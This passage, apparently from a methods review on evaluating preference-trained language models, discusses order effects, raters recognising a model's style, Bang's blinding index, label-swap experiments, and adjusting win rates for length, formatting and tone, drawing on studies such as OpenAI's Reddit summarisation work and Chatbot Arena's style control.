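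Watts and colleagues tested whether order affected judgments of side-by-side text by repeating 10% of their pairs with the responses swapped. On average, the human verdict stayed the same for more than 90% of these pairs. Some of the changes may have been ordinary inconsistency that would have appeared without the swap. But the 30 models varied widely in quality, so many comparisons may have been easy. Order could matter more between two versions of the same model, because they could be closer in quality.

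People who use a tool while working may be less attentive than paid raters. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) used choices from Copilot Arena but kept only those in which the programmer accepted the second suggestion. Programmers might accept the first while barely looking at the second, so choosing the second is better evidence that they compared the two. The filter was a precaution and does not measure how often programmers accepted the first suggestion without comparing the two.

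There is more evidence on AI judges, and the effects of order can be very large. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) had AI judges compare responses in both orders. The judges chose whichever response came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs, in which judges chose the text shown first between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the judge and the texts. In the median run, order decided 40% of the items.

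Single-answer judging doesn't completely protect AI judges from order effects. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had models score one answer at a time from a list of possible scores. Some models favoured scores near the top of the list, and others favoured those near the bottom. Reordering the list changed which answer ranked highest on 15% to 41% of prompts.

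Figures for AI judges cannot stand in for figures about people. A study that uses both should estimate g separately for each.

### When balancing is enough

Balancing the order is enough to compare two models fairly if coming first helps each of them by the same amount, because the trained model benefits from that advantage in half the comparisons and is hurt by the same advantage in the other half.

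A plain average over the two orders can still differ from the order-free win rate. In the example above, the average of 70% and 54% is 62%, almost exactly the order-free figure. With win rates of 95% and 60%, the average is 77.5%, but the model gives an order-free rate of about 84%. Cai and colleagues explain that the two figures are not linearly related. Under this model, the average is always closer to 50% than the order-free rate is, but the same side is ahead in both. Researchers should state which figure they report, because the average describes what raters chose across both orders, while the order-free rate estimates what they would choose if order had no influence.

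Balancing the order also leaves some noise in individual verdicts, because two people with identical tastes may disagree about a close pair if they saw it in opposite orders. Broukhim and colleagues recommend collecting ratings on a continuous scale, since an analyst can adjust these for order afterwards but cannot adjust a single yes-or-no choice.

An order effect is harder to handle when it varies with the answers. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) criticises Davidson and Beaver's model for assuming the same effect at every level of strength, and lets the effect vary with strength. In a study of language models, coming first might help good answers but hurt bad ones.

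An order effect of constant size would still change more verdicts among close pairs. With g fixed at 0.34, two equally good models each win about 58% of comparisons when shown first and 42% when shown second. If one model leads by d = 3, its win rate falls only from about 97% when first to 93% when second. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that an AI judge's order bias was larger for closely matched models and almost disappeared for mismatched ones, but a constant effect could explain this pattern.

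*Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first of two résumés when both were in the top quality tier and the second when both were in any of the three lower tiers. A constant position effect cannot explain this reversal. The researchers knew of no report of such a reversal in human decisions.

Length could cause a similar problem. Suppose raters who start with a long answer only skim the other one, while those who start with a short answer read both properly. If the trained model writes the longer answers, coming first might add 0.4 to its logit, while coming second has no effect. A balanced study would then overestimate its lead under careful reading by 0.2, because it averages the two orders. Human raters may not behave this way. For AI judges, Xu and colleagues cite *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that the quality gap affects order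 bias significantly and the difference in length does not.

Researchers can look for such patterns by estimating g separately for pairs of similar length and pairs of very different length, or for easy and hard questions. If the estimates differ, the statistical model needs a term for the interaction. Showing each rater only one answer to a question avoids the order effect within pairs, but is less sensitive than direct comparison.

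### A medical study with numbered responses

In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025) compared a model's answers to medical exam questions before and after training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small instruction-following model from Meta, and then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in a set format. It penalized the model for revealing the answer without reasoning or writing too much before the marked reasoning section. The study's human evaluation has the same before-and-after design as comparisons of preference training, although the model was trained on rewards that a program could check, not on preferences.

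Fifteen people with college degrees but no clinical expertise each judged ten pairs, giving 150 judgments. They chose the response that followed the format better, or answered "both" or "neither". Bin Tarek and Beheshti call the trained model's answer "Response #1" and the untrained model's "Response #2", and their results use the same numbering. They do not mention randomising or swapping the positions. This suggests that the trained model always came first, but the researchers could have shuffled the answers in the survey and renumbered them for the paper.

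Participants chose Response #1 in 74 cases, Response #2 in 25, both in 35 and neither in 16. The trained model therefore won about 75% of the 99 decided comparisons. If it was always shown first, that figure reflects d + g, and the two can't be estimated separately from this study's data. Order could account for the whole lead only if g were about 1.1, enough for the first of two equal answers to win 75% of the time. The human studies above found much smaller effects, mostly in favour of the second answer. Position alone therefore probably doesn't explain the lead, though it could have made it larger or smaller.

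Fixed positions could also have weakened the blinding. A participant who noticed in the first few pairs that Response #1 was tidier could have kept choosing it without reading the rest carefully. The label "#1" might also have suggested a ranking. Randomly swapping the two answers for each participant and question would have prevented both problems with no extra work.

The paper also overstates the lead, putting Response #1 ahead by "more than five times" when 74 against 25 is about three times. The reported chi-square statistic is 13.36, but the published counts give about 52. The test checks whether all four options were equally popular, so even a large number of "both" answers could produce a significant result. It also treats the 150 judgments as independent, although they came from 15 people and ten questions. The trained model led on eight questions, tied on one and trailed on one,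 which still favours it, but ten questions are a small sample.

The automatic results are another reason for caution. The trained Llama model correctly answered 42% of questions from the same medical exam dataset, and the untrained one 41%. The program that checked for format violations flagged 6% of the trained model's answers and 3% of the untrained model's. Participants may have noticed format improvements that the program missed, or they may have responded to something else about the answers or to their position. Repeating the survey with the positions swapped could test whether position had an effect.

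## When raters can tell which model wrote an answer

Raters who recognise a model by its style may favour its answers because they think the newer model wrote them. How much this biases a study depends on how well raters recognise the models and how much recognising them changes the verdicts, and researchers can test both.

### Habits that identify a model

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, the same prompts and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. On new answers, it identified the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. ChatGPT often began with "certainly", while Claude often referred back to the prompt with phrases such as "based on the text". The first word or word fragment of an answer was enough for about 50% accuracy. When the researchers replaced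 every word with a placeholder, leaving only the formatting, the classifier was still right 73.1% of the time.

Formatting revealed much less about raw models, probably because they mostly write plain text. The classifier picked the right one of four raw models 38.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Raw models have other habits that identify them, such as drifting off the question or repeating themselves. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave models about 500 words by a human writer and asked for 500 more in the same style. One text from the smaller raw version of Llama 3 used the name Deborah 308 times. The instruction-tuned versions sometimes began with "Here is the continuation of the text". They also used far more clauses like "leaning on his agility" than people did, while the raw versions stayed closer to human rates.

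The contrast may be weaker with recent raw models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that these models' training data may include text written by other language models, so they may have picked up some chatbot habits before any later training.

Preference training can change a model's style even if people wrote all the answers it learns from. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models on human answers from online forums. They weighted each answer in proportion to e^(λs), where s is its popularity score and λ sets how much popularity counts. Suppose people write chatty and formal answers equally often, and the formal ones score +1 and the chatty ones −1. The training target is then 50% formal answers at λ = 0 and 88% at λ = 1. As λ moved away from zero in either direction, the models assigned lower probabilities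 to new human answers. Models first fitted to human writing also moved away from it when trained with DPO on pairs of human answers.

SFT may already have created much of the style, though. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 at each stage of training and found that many of the differences between the two families became pronounced during SFT. Later stages widened the differences in openings, closings and headers but narrowed the difference in how heavily they used lists. An SFT model and its preference-trained successor may therefore share many habits that the raw model lacks.

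### From spotting AI text to telling two models apart

Some people are very good at spotting AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired annotators to read non-fiction articles, half by journalists and half by AI models given the same titles. Four annotators who rarely used chatbots, or never used them for writing, did little better than chance. They caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about half of the human ones, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. Five frequent users, with no training or feedback, caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of 300 articles.

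The five annotators' skill at spotting AI-written articles depended partly on which model wrote them. One annotator had never used Claude and relied heavily on typical "AI vocabulary". When judging Claude's articles alongside human ones, this annotator caught 80% of Claude's and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones. Another annotator caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model released during the study.

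*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) reports similar skill among expert annotators in several languages, who were right 87.6% of the time on about 9,000 examples. Crowdworkers can be much worse. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, showed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a human text and an AI text and asked which was human. The workers were wrong about half the time for rephrased paragraphs and persuasive essays, and 43% of the time for news summaries. Recruiting raters who seldom use chatbots may therefore reduce recognition, but the results then describe a narrower group.

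An annotator who can tell AI text from human text may still be unable to tell a trained model from its predecessor, because signs such as "AI vocabulary" may appear in the output of both. Two studies of automatic detectors are limited in the same way, because they tested how well AI text could be told from human text. Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, found that RLHF made the output of a small Llama model longer, more repetitive and easier to detect as AI text. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), a detector scored 97.33% on a base model and 100% on versions trained with DPO.

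Sun and colleagues tested this more directly with a classifier that told the raw version of Qwen2.5-7B from its instruction-tuned version with 96.8% accuracy. In their main experiments, however, raw models continued web text while tuned models answered chat prompts. If this test used the same setup, the classifier could have relied on differences caused by the prompts. Reinhart and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every model the same passages. Their classifier chose among a human writer and six models. Most of its mistakes were between models of the same kind but different sizes, and it seldom confused raw Llama with tuned Llama.

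Both tests compare a raw model with a fully tuned one. An SFT model and its preference-trained successor could be much harder to tell apart. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different raw models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the classifier's accuracy at distinguishing them fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, with 50% expected by chance. None of these studies asked people to tell an SFT model from its successor.

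People don't necessarily notice the same clues as a classifier. Across 18 models, Qiu and colleagues found that opening and closing phrases separated models better than any of the other 23 features they measured. But when annotators judged how alike two answers were in form, their ratings depended far more on lists, headers and length than on those phrases.

### Measuring recognition with Bang's index

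Drug trials offer a way to measure recognition in the raters themselves. Researchers ask participants which treatment they think they received, usually allowing "I don't know", and compare the guesses with the truth. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* compares several ways to summarise the result. Bang's index, named after the biostatistician Heejung Bang, has a simple formula:

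Bang's index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers

Suppose raters see 100 of the trained model's answers, one at a time, and guess whether each came from the trained model or the reference model. They are right 60 times, wrong 20 times and say "don't know" 20 times. The index is (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.40. It would be 1 if every guess were right, −1 if every guess were wrong and 0 if right and wrong guesses were equally common.

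The "don't know" answers stay in the denominator. Dropping them would raise the index to 0.50 and make recognition look more widespread than it was. They don't count towards the numerator because, as *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* explains, people who say "don't know" may have a hunch but want to seem balanced. Bang's index therefore gives most weight to definite guesses.

With 100 independent guesses, the 95% margin of error around an index of 0.40 is about 0.16. The margin is usually larger if the guesses come from only a few raters. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?* treats values between −0.2 and 0.2 as random guessing, but with thousands of guesses, even a small index can show that raters sometimes recognize the model.

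Each model needs its own index, as a trial of household water filters in the Democratic Republic of Congo illustrates. Most households believed they had a real filter, whichever kind they had. *Field Assessment of a Novel Household-Based Water Filtration Device* reports that 97 of the 99 households with a real filter guessed correctly and 2 guessed wrongly, for an index of 0.96. Of the 93 households with a fake filter, 74 thought theirs was real, 17 guessed that it was fake and 2 didn't know, which gives an index of −0.61. (The published figure, −0.63, leaves out the "don't know" answers.) The index for the real filters, taken alone, would suggest that blinding had failed completely.

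*A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* criticises Bang's index for indicating that blinding failed even when patients' guesses hardly depend on their treatment. In one acupuncture trial it discusses, patients guessed "real" over "sham" by 33 to 11 with real acupuncture and by 36 to 9 with sham. Bang's index is about 0.50 for the first group and −0.60 for the second.

Adding the two indices shows whether raters can tell the models apart or just tend to guess "trained". If they guess "trained" for 60% of each model's answers, "reference" for 20% and "don't know" for the rest, the indices are 0.40 and −0.40. The sum is zero, so raters favor "trained" but can't tell the models apart. If both indices are 0.40, raters can tell them apart. When raters see both answers together, one guess covers both, so there is only one index to calculate.

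Raters also need to understand what they are guessing. Few people have used an SFT model, and "the older version" might suggest bad grammar to one rater and short answers to another. Researchers could instead show them labelled samples from models X and Y and ask which model wrote a new answer. Because the samples teach raters to recognise each model's style, this test should come after they have given all their verdicts. *Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials* notes that even drug trials have no established way to ask the question or analyse the replies.

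### Why correct guesses don't prove bias

A patient whose pain disappears has good reason to think the pill was real. The clinical epidemiologist David Sackett was among those who warned that patients' guesses at the end of a trial may therefore reflect how well the treatment worked. *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain* makes the same point about guesses collected during or after treatment. Asking right after the first treatment reduces the problem but can't show whether blinding lasted. The article also cites a review of 1,599 blinded trials, of which only 31 reported any test of blinding. According to *Do randomized clinical trials with inadequate blinding report enhanced placebo effects*, the CONSORT guidelines for reporting trials dropped their requirement to report the success of blinding because nobody could tell whether effectiveness caused unblinding or the reverse.

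Gevers‐Montoro, Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalyzed a trial of spinal manipulation in *Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking?* and found markedly larger treatment effects among participants who had guessed their treatment. However, how patients in the placebo group had responded earlier may have influenced which treatment they believed they had received.

Suppose raters approve 80% of the answers they attribute to the trained model and 55% of those they attribute to the reference model. They may be favouring the model they think is better. They may also be approving good answers and then assuming that the better model wrote them. For example, an unbiased rater could guess "trained" because an answer correctly explains why bread goes stale in the fridge.

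Judgments of quality can also lead people to guess wrong. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of pairs but tended to assume that the more readable text was human. This tendency was stronger among those who got no feedback on their guesses. Zhu and colleagues found a statistical link between workers' guesses and their preferences, although most guesses were little better than chance. An index near zero therefore doesn't show that beliefs have no influence. But if raters are wrong equally often about both models, that influence should mostly cancel out of the comparison.

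The timing of the question matters too. Zhu and colleagues asked for the guess before the preference, which may have encouraged workers to make the two agree. If raters guess afterwards, their verdict can influence the guess. A study could randomly assign raters to guess before each verdict, guess after it, or never guess. If the trained model's win rate is higher when raters guess first, thinking about the source probably affects their choices. For the main results, it is safer to ask only at the end of the session, so that raters don't spend it trying to identify the models.

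Raters' reasons can show what they based their guesses on. "It opened with 'Certainly!'" suggests a guess based on style, while "it got the starch right" suggests one based on quality. The frequent chatbot users in Russell and colleagues' study highlighted words such as "crucial" and noticed formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The other annotators treated any fancy word as a sign of AI. People don't always know what influenced them, so their reasons are only suggestive.

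### Experiments with true and false labels

Researchers can randomly assign the labels that tell raters which model wrote each answer. If raters then judge the same answer differently under different labels, the labels caused the difference.

Zhu and colleagues tested this with 16,200 judgments. Some workers saw the pairs without labels, some saw correct "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" labels, and some saw the labels swapped. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used the same three conditions with 556 people and 13 AI models. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small incident in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. Participants chose the passage that better matched the named style. The table shows how often raters chose the AI text.

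| Raters and task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues: people, rephrasing | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues: people, summaries | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues: people, persuasion | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |
| Haverals and Martin: people, literary style | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Haverals and Martin: AI models, literary style | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

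Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 32 to 37 points in Zhu and colleagues' tasks and by 13.7 points in Haverals and Martin's. The experiments used different tasks and participants, so the reason for the difference in effect is unclear.

The method used for order effects also works here. For Haverals and Martin's human participants, the logits under true and swapped labels are −0.09 and 0.47. Their average, 0.19, converts to a rate of about 55%, almost the same as without labels. Half their difference, 0.28, is the advantage of being labelled human, which would raise a 50% win rate to 57%.

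Labels don't always have a clear effect on ratings. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers gave short stories an average rating of 4.72 when they were labelled as human-written, 4.52 when labelled as AI-written and 4.37 when unlabelled. These differences were small enough to be due to chance, though a study of that size could have missed a modest effect.

These experiments measure how raters respond when told the source, but blinded raters can only guess it. Combining the label effect with Bang's index gives a rough estimate of the bias in a blinded study. Suppose raters judge answers side by side, and a label naming the trained model raises its win rate by 7 points while a false label lowers it by 7. If a guess had the same effect as a label, an index of 0.40 would imply a bias of 0.40 × 7, or about 3 points. A guess probably influences raters less than an explicit label, so the true figure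 may be smaller. The labels would have to say "newer model" and "older model", because a preference for human writers is weak evidence of how raters feel about newer models.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight AI judges on medical answers and found that they favoured their own answers even when the models' names were hidden. Revealing the names reduced this bias by about 8%. The judges were probably responding to features such as style, formatting or ways of reasoning.

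### Rewriting both answers in one style

Another approach is to make the answers harder to recognise. An editor or a third language model can rewrite both in the same plain style, without knowing which model wrote which. Raters then judge the rewritten versions.

Paraphrasing or translating answers does little to stop a program from identifying which model wrote them. When Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the answers of four instruction-tuned models, a classifier trained on the paraphrases still identified 92.2% of them, compared with 96.3% of the originals. Accuracy was 92.7% when the answers were translated into Chinese. Summarising them in one paragraph reduced it much further, to 57.5%, but this was still well above the 25% expected by chance. The models' answers evidently differ in content as well as phrasing.

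Even one-word answers can identify a model if there are enough of them. In *Forty Questions* (2026), researchers queried ten models under random code names, compared their answers with profiles of known models, and recorded their guesses before reading the key. With more than 90 questions per model, all ten guesses were right. Human raters are unlikely to keep such a tally, but they may still recognize AI writing after it has been paraphrased. In a test by Russell and colleagues that included paraphrased AI articles, the majority vote of five frequent users of language models classified all 60 articles correctly.

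Asking both models to write plainly from the start is simpler, but it changes the task. A model limited to 100 words may leave out a step it would otherwise have explained. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the classifier still identified which model wrote an answer 93.0% of the time under such a limit and 91.4% of the time when the models had to avoid formatting.

Rewriting can also remove part of what preference training changed. The trained model may have learned to put the answer first, number the steps or admit uncertainty. If those habits help readers, an editor who removes them makes the model look less useful than it is. The editor might also correct a mistake or introduce one, so researchers need to check the rewritten answers against the gold labels again. No change of style will make a refusal resemble an answer. Researchers can instead control statistically for length or formatting,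 which leaves the text intact but adjusts only for the features they measure.

Researchers can show some raters the original answers and others the rewritten ones. Suppose the trained model wins 70% of the original comparisons and 58% of the rewritten ones. The editor could have caused the 12-point drop by removing style that had swayed raters, removing presentation that had helped them, or damaging the answers. If the rewritten answers are as accurate as the originals, errors introduced by the editor are a less likely explanation. Researchers could also ask raters a factual question about what they had just read. If raters understood the original answers better, the editor had removed something useful.

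## Length, formatting and tone as rival explanations

Raters who don't know which model wrote an answer may still prefer it because it is longer, neater or more confident. Preference training often changes all three. Researchers can estimate how much of a model's lead would remain if both models' answers were equally long or had the same formatting. But a longer answer may also be more complete, so adjusting for length can remove part of a real improvement.

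### Why training changes length and tone

A rater can quickly see that an answer is detailed and sounds confident, but checking its facts may take several minutes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers score 900 texts for overall quality and another mark particular kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to penalise refusals more than factual errors.

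Crowdworkers also preferred longer texts, up to the point where the texts became repetitive. In a second experiment, ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, though Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether assertiveness affected the perception of quality or the reverse.

Training can easily change how long and how confident a model's answers are. A model can lengthen any answer without adding anything new, so even a slight preference for length among raters can raise its scores on every question.

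A reward model may exaggerate people's preference for longer summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues asked people to improve existing summaries, then checked whether other people and the reward model preferred the edited versions. People and the reward model each chose the edited version about 89% of the time when it was longer than the original. When it was shorter, people chose it 76% of the time and the reward model 66%.

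Preference training doesn't have to lengthen answers. For a model trained to be concise, such as Olmo 3, a study might need to adjust for shorter answers instead of longer ones.

### OpenAI's Reddit summaries

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used a forerunner of the InstructGPT recipe to train models to summarise Reddit posts. For supervised fine-tuning, they used summaries that people had written of their own posts.

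In the final evaluation, raters compared the models' summaries with those the posters had written. They preferred the summaries from a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning, and about 70% for the largest preference-trained model, which had 6.7 billion parameters.

The preference-trained models also wrote longer summaries. The team tried to limit the influence of length by keeping only posts whose original summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens (words or fragments of words), but a model could still gain by writing close to 48 tokens.

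In one post, a 20-year-old asked for advice about a first date at the beach. The SFT model summarized the post in 25 words. The preference-trained model used 28 and mentioned that the couple would cycle there and that the writer was nervous. Its summary also ended with "Thanks!", which added no information.

Raters' scores suggest that much of the extra length was useful. On seven-point scales, the preference-trained models beat the SFT models on accuracy, coherence and overall quality. They did particularly well on coverage, which is how much of the post's important information a summary includes. The instructions may have encouraged longer summaries, because they listed six qualities in rough order of importance and put conciseness fifth.

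### Estimating the lead at equal length

To separate out the effect of length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting which of two outcomes will happen. The regression predicted the raters' choices from the identities of the two models and the logarithm of the ratio between the summaries' lengths. For a trained model and a reference model, this amounts to:

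logit P(trained model wins) = m + b × ln(length of its answer / length of the reference model's answer)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, as in the model of order effects. The coefficient b shows how strongly raters' choices depend on relative length, and m is the trained model's lead when the answers are equally long. The researchers estimate both, then set the logarithm of the length ratio to zero and convert the remaining term, m, into a win rate.

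Suppose, for illustration, that the trained model wins 65% of comparisons, its answers are typically 1.6 times as long, and b is 0.8. The logit of 65% is 0.62, and length contributes 0.8 × ln 1.6, or 0.38. Subtracting that leaves 0.24, which corresponds to a win rate of about 56%. If b were 0.4, the adjusted win rate would be 61%, and if b were 1.2, it would be 51%.

Estimating b requires pairs with different length ratios. If the trained model's answers were always 1.6 times as long, the regression could not separate a preference for that model from a preference for length. The same problem arises with the order effect when one model's answer always comes first.

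In the Reddit study, adjusting for length lowered the preference-trained models' win rates against the posters' summaries by about 5 points, leaving the largest model at about 65%. Length explained roughly a third of the gap between that model and the SFT model of the same size. The preference-trained model's summaries also scored higher than the SFT model's at each length.

The adjustment is less reliable when the models' outputs barely overlap in length. The Reddit-trained models also summarised news articles, and summaries from the largest preference-trained one averaged 175 characters, while the news sites' own averaged 314. Raters gave the model's summaries an average of 5.25 out of 7, and the score rose by 0.87 for every extra 100 characters. Extrapolating to 314 characters gives a score of about 6.5, higher than any system in the study. But the standard deviation of the model's summary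 lengths was only 30 characters, so raters had seen almost nothing from it near 314. Stiennon and colleagues conclude only that longer summaries would probably have scored better.

### Asking raters to allow for length

A year later, several of the same researchers trained models to summarise whole books and accounted for length in the ratings themselves. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) asked raters how good each summary was given its length, so a 300-word summary had to meet a higher standard than a 100-word one.

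The instruction to raters was partly meant to stop the models from writing the longest summaries allowed. Raters' judgments also trained the reward model, so an instruction that changed those judgments could change what the model learned, whereas a regression applied after training changes only the reported result.

The instruction is hard for raters to follow because they have to imagine how good a summary of that length could be. It also changes what they are judging. A short summary that leaves out the ending of a novel might be very good for its length and still be less useful than a longer one.

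### Style adjustments on public leaderboards

In August 2024, the operators of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare anonymous models, added a similar adjustment to their public ranking. The regression in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) includes length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, it divides the difference between the two answers' values by their sum. A 20-token difference therefore counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40.

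Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. (LMSYS rescaled the features, so the 0.249 isn't comparable with the 0.8 in the example above.) Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because longer answers tend to contain more lists. The length coefficient may likewise include the effects of unmeasured features, such as thoroughness.

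With the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top model stayed first.

The site, now called Arena, later extended the method to emoji and tone. For Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a Google model classified the tone of each chatbot's responses on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. A good answer to that request is partly harsh, so adjusting for tone would discount something the user wanted.

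Style adjustment has continued since then. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes it in the method for a rival leaderboard, and Arena was still maintaining style-controlled rankings of text models in 2026. In a discussion titled *Text style control is out of sync*, a user reported that the public dataset lacked a recent Gemini model, and a maintainer updated the dataset by hand.

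Since July 2026, Arena has also ranked models using reward models based on its users' preferences, according to its *Product Changelog*. Unless Arena corrects these rankings for style too, they could reproduce users' preference for length, or exaggerate it as OpenAI's reward model did.

### Experiments on tone and length

Models with different styles also differ in knowledge, so leaderboard votes can't show that style caused a preference. Experiments can change the style deliberately.

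In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models a hidden instruction to respond either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers marked factual errors and were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also carefully checked a sample themselves. The table shows the share of responses, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
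|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The cautious responses may have contained fewer actual errors partly because they tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers also acknowledge that their own labels were not strictly unbiased. But the gap between the crowdworkers' and researchers' figures was about 5 points for cautious responses and 22 for assertive ones, which is strong evidence that tone affected what crowdworkers noticed.

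A rater's general impression can also affect judgments of fact. When the researchers paired a response with the wrong question, crowdworkers reported more factual errors in it, even though they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the question.

Prompts produced these tones, so the experiment doesn't show that preference training makes models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence of that. Llama 2 13B Chat, which had gone through RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality scores, but the models also differed in base model and training data.

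Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested the effect of length while keeping the model's answer the same. They had 179 people read AI answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimate the chance that each was correct. Some answers came with a long explanation, some with a short one, and some with only a phrase such as "I am not sure". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34.

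People trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of answers, one correct and one incorrect, they would have put more confidence in the correct one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with only the phrase. Guessing would give 50%, and the difference between conditions could easily be due to chance. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, so people who can check an explanation might benefit more from a long one.

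Confident wording also raised trust, which can be useful. Steyvers and colleagues selected cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when that confidence was low. In those cases, people distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than with the models' default explanations. If preference training taught a model to sound confident only when it was likely to be right, adjusting for tone would hide a real benefit.

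### A convincing imitation of ChatGPT

Training on another model's answers can also make a model more impressive without making it more accurate. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on conversations with ChatGPT. About 70 crowdworkers compared the imitations' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, in random order and without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's.

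On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the imitation training made LLaMA worse. The 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 17 to 10, while ChatGPT scored 31. But LLaMA's style became more like ChatGPT's. GPT-4 judged 57% of the original LLaMA's answers to have an authoritative tone, compared with 98% after training. When ChatGPT's answer contained a list, LLaMA's also did 13% of the time before training and 81% after.

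Gudibande and colleagues plausibly argue that the crowdworkers missed factual errors because the answers were confident and well structured. But the ratings and accuracy scores came from different questions, so they don't show how many wrong answers the crowdworkers approved. The imitation models also followed instructions much better than the original LLaMA, which is a real improvement. They were trained by supervised fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers, so the study shows how far style and accuracy can diverge but doesn't measure the effect of preference training.

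### Adjusting for something that training changed

Stiennon and colleagues call length a confounding factor. A confounder usually influences both who gets a treatment and what happens to them. For instance, if older people are more likely to choose a drug and more likely to fall ill, a comparison of users with non-users needs to adjust for age. The drug can't change anyone's age, so the adjustment doesn't remove any of the drug's effect.

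In a before-and-after comparison, both models answer the same questions, and training causes the difference in length. Statisticians call length a mediator here because training changes it and it then influences the outcome. Adjusting for length removes any part of training's effect that passes through it.

In the earlier example, the unadjusted win rate of 65% is how often raters preferred the trained model's answers as written, and the adjusted 56% estimates how often they would prefer them if both models' answers were equally long. A developer choosing which model to release may care more about the first figure, while a researcher looking for padding may want the second.

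The length-adjusted win rate cannot show whether the extra words were padding. For example, two trained models might both win 65% of comparisons, write answers 1.6 times as long as the reference model's, and have a length coefficient of 0.8. Asked whether bread keeps longer in the fridge, one uses its extra words to explain how to freeze the loaf, while the other praises the question and repeats its conclusion. The regression adjusts both win rates to 56%, although for the first model this removes a real improvement. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

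Adjusting for length can also bias the comparison. Suppose the trained model usually writes 160 words and the reference model 100. When both write 130, the trained model's answer may be missing something, while the reference model's may be unusually thorough. Equal-length pairs would then match the trained model's weaker answers with the reference model's stronger ones and understate the trained model's lead.

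### Matching, length limits and padding

Regression uses every pair, but its result depends on the assumed relationship between length and preference. The formula above assumes that each doubling of relative length has the same effect on the logit. That assumption could fail for very long answers, since Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers liked longer texts only until they became repetitive. The regression also doesn't adjust for a feature, such as a confident tone, unless it includes that feature or a proxy for it.

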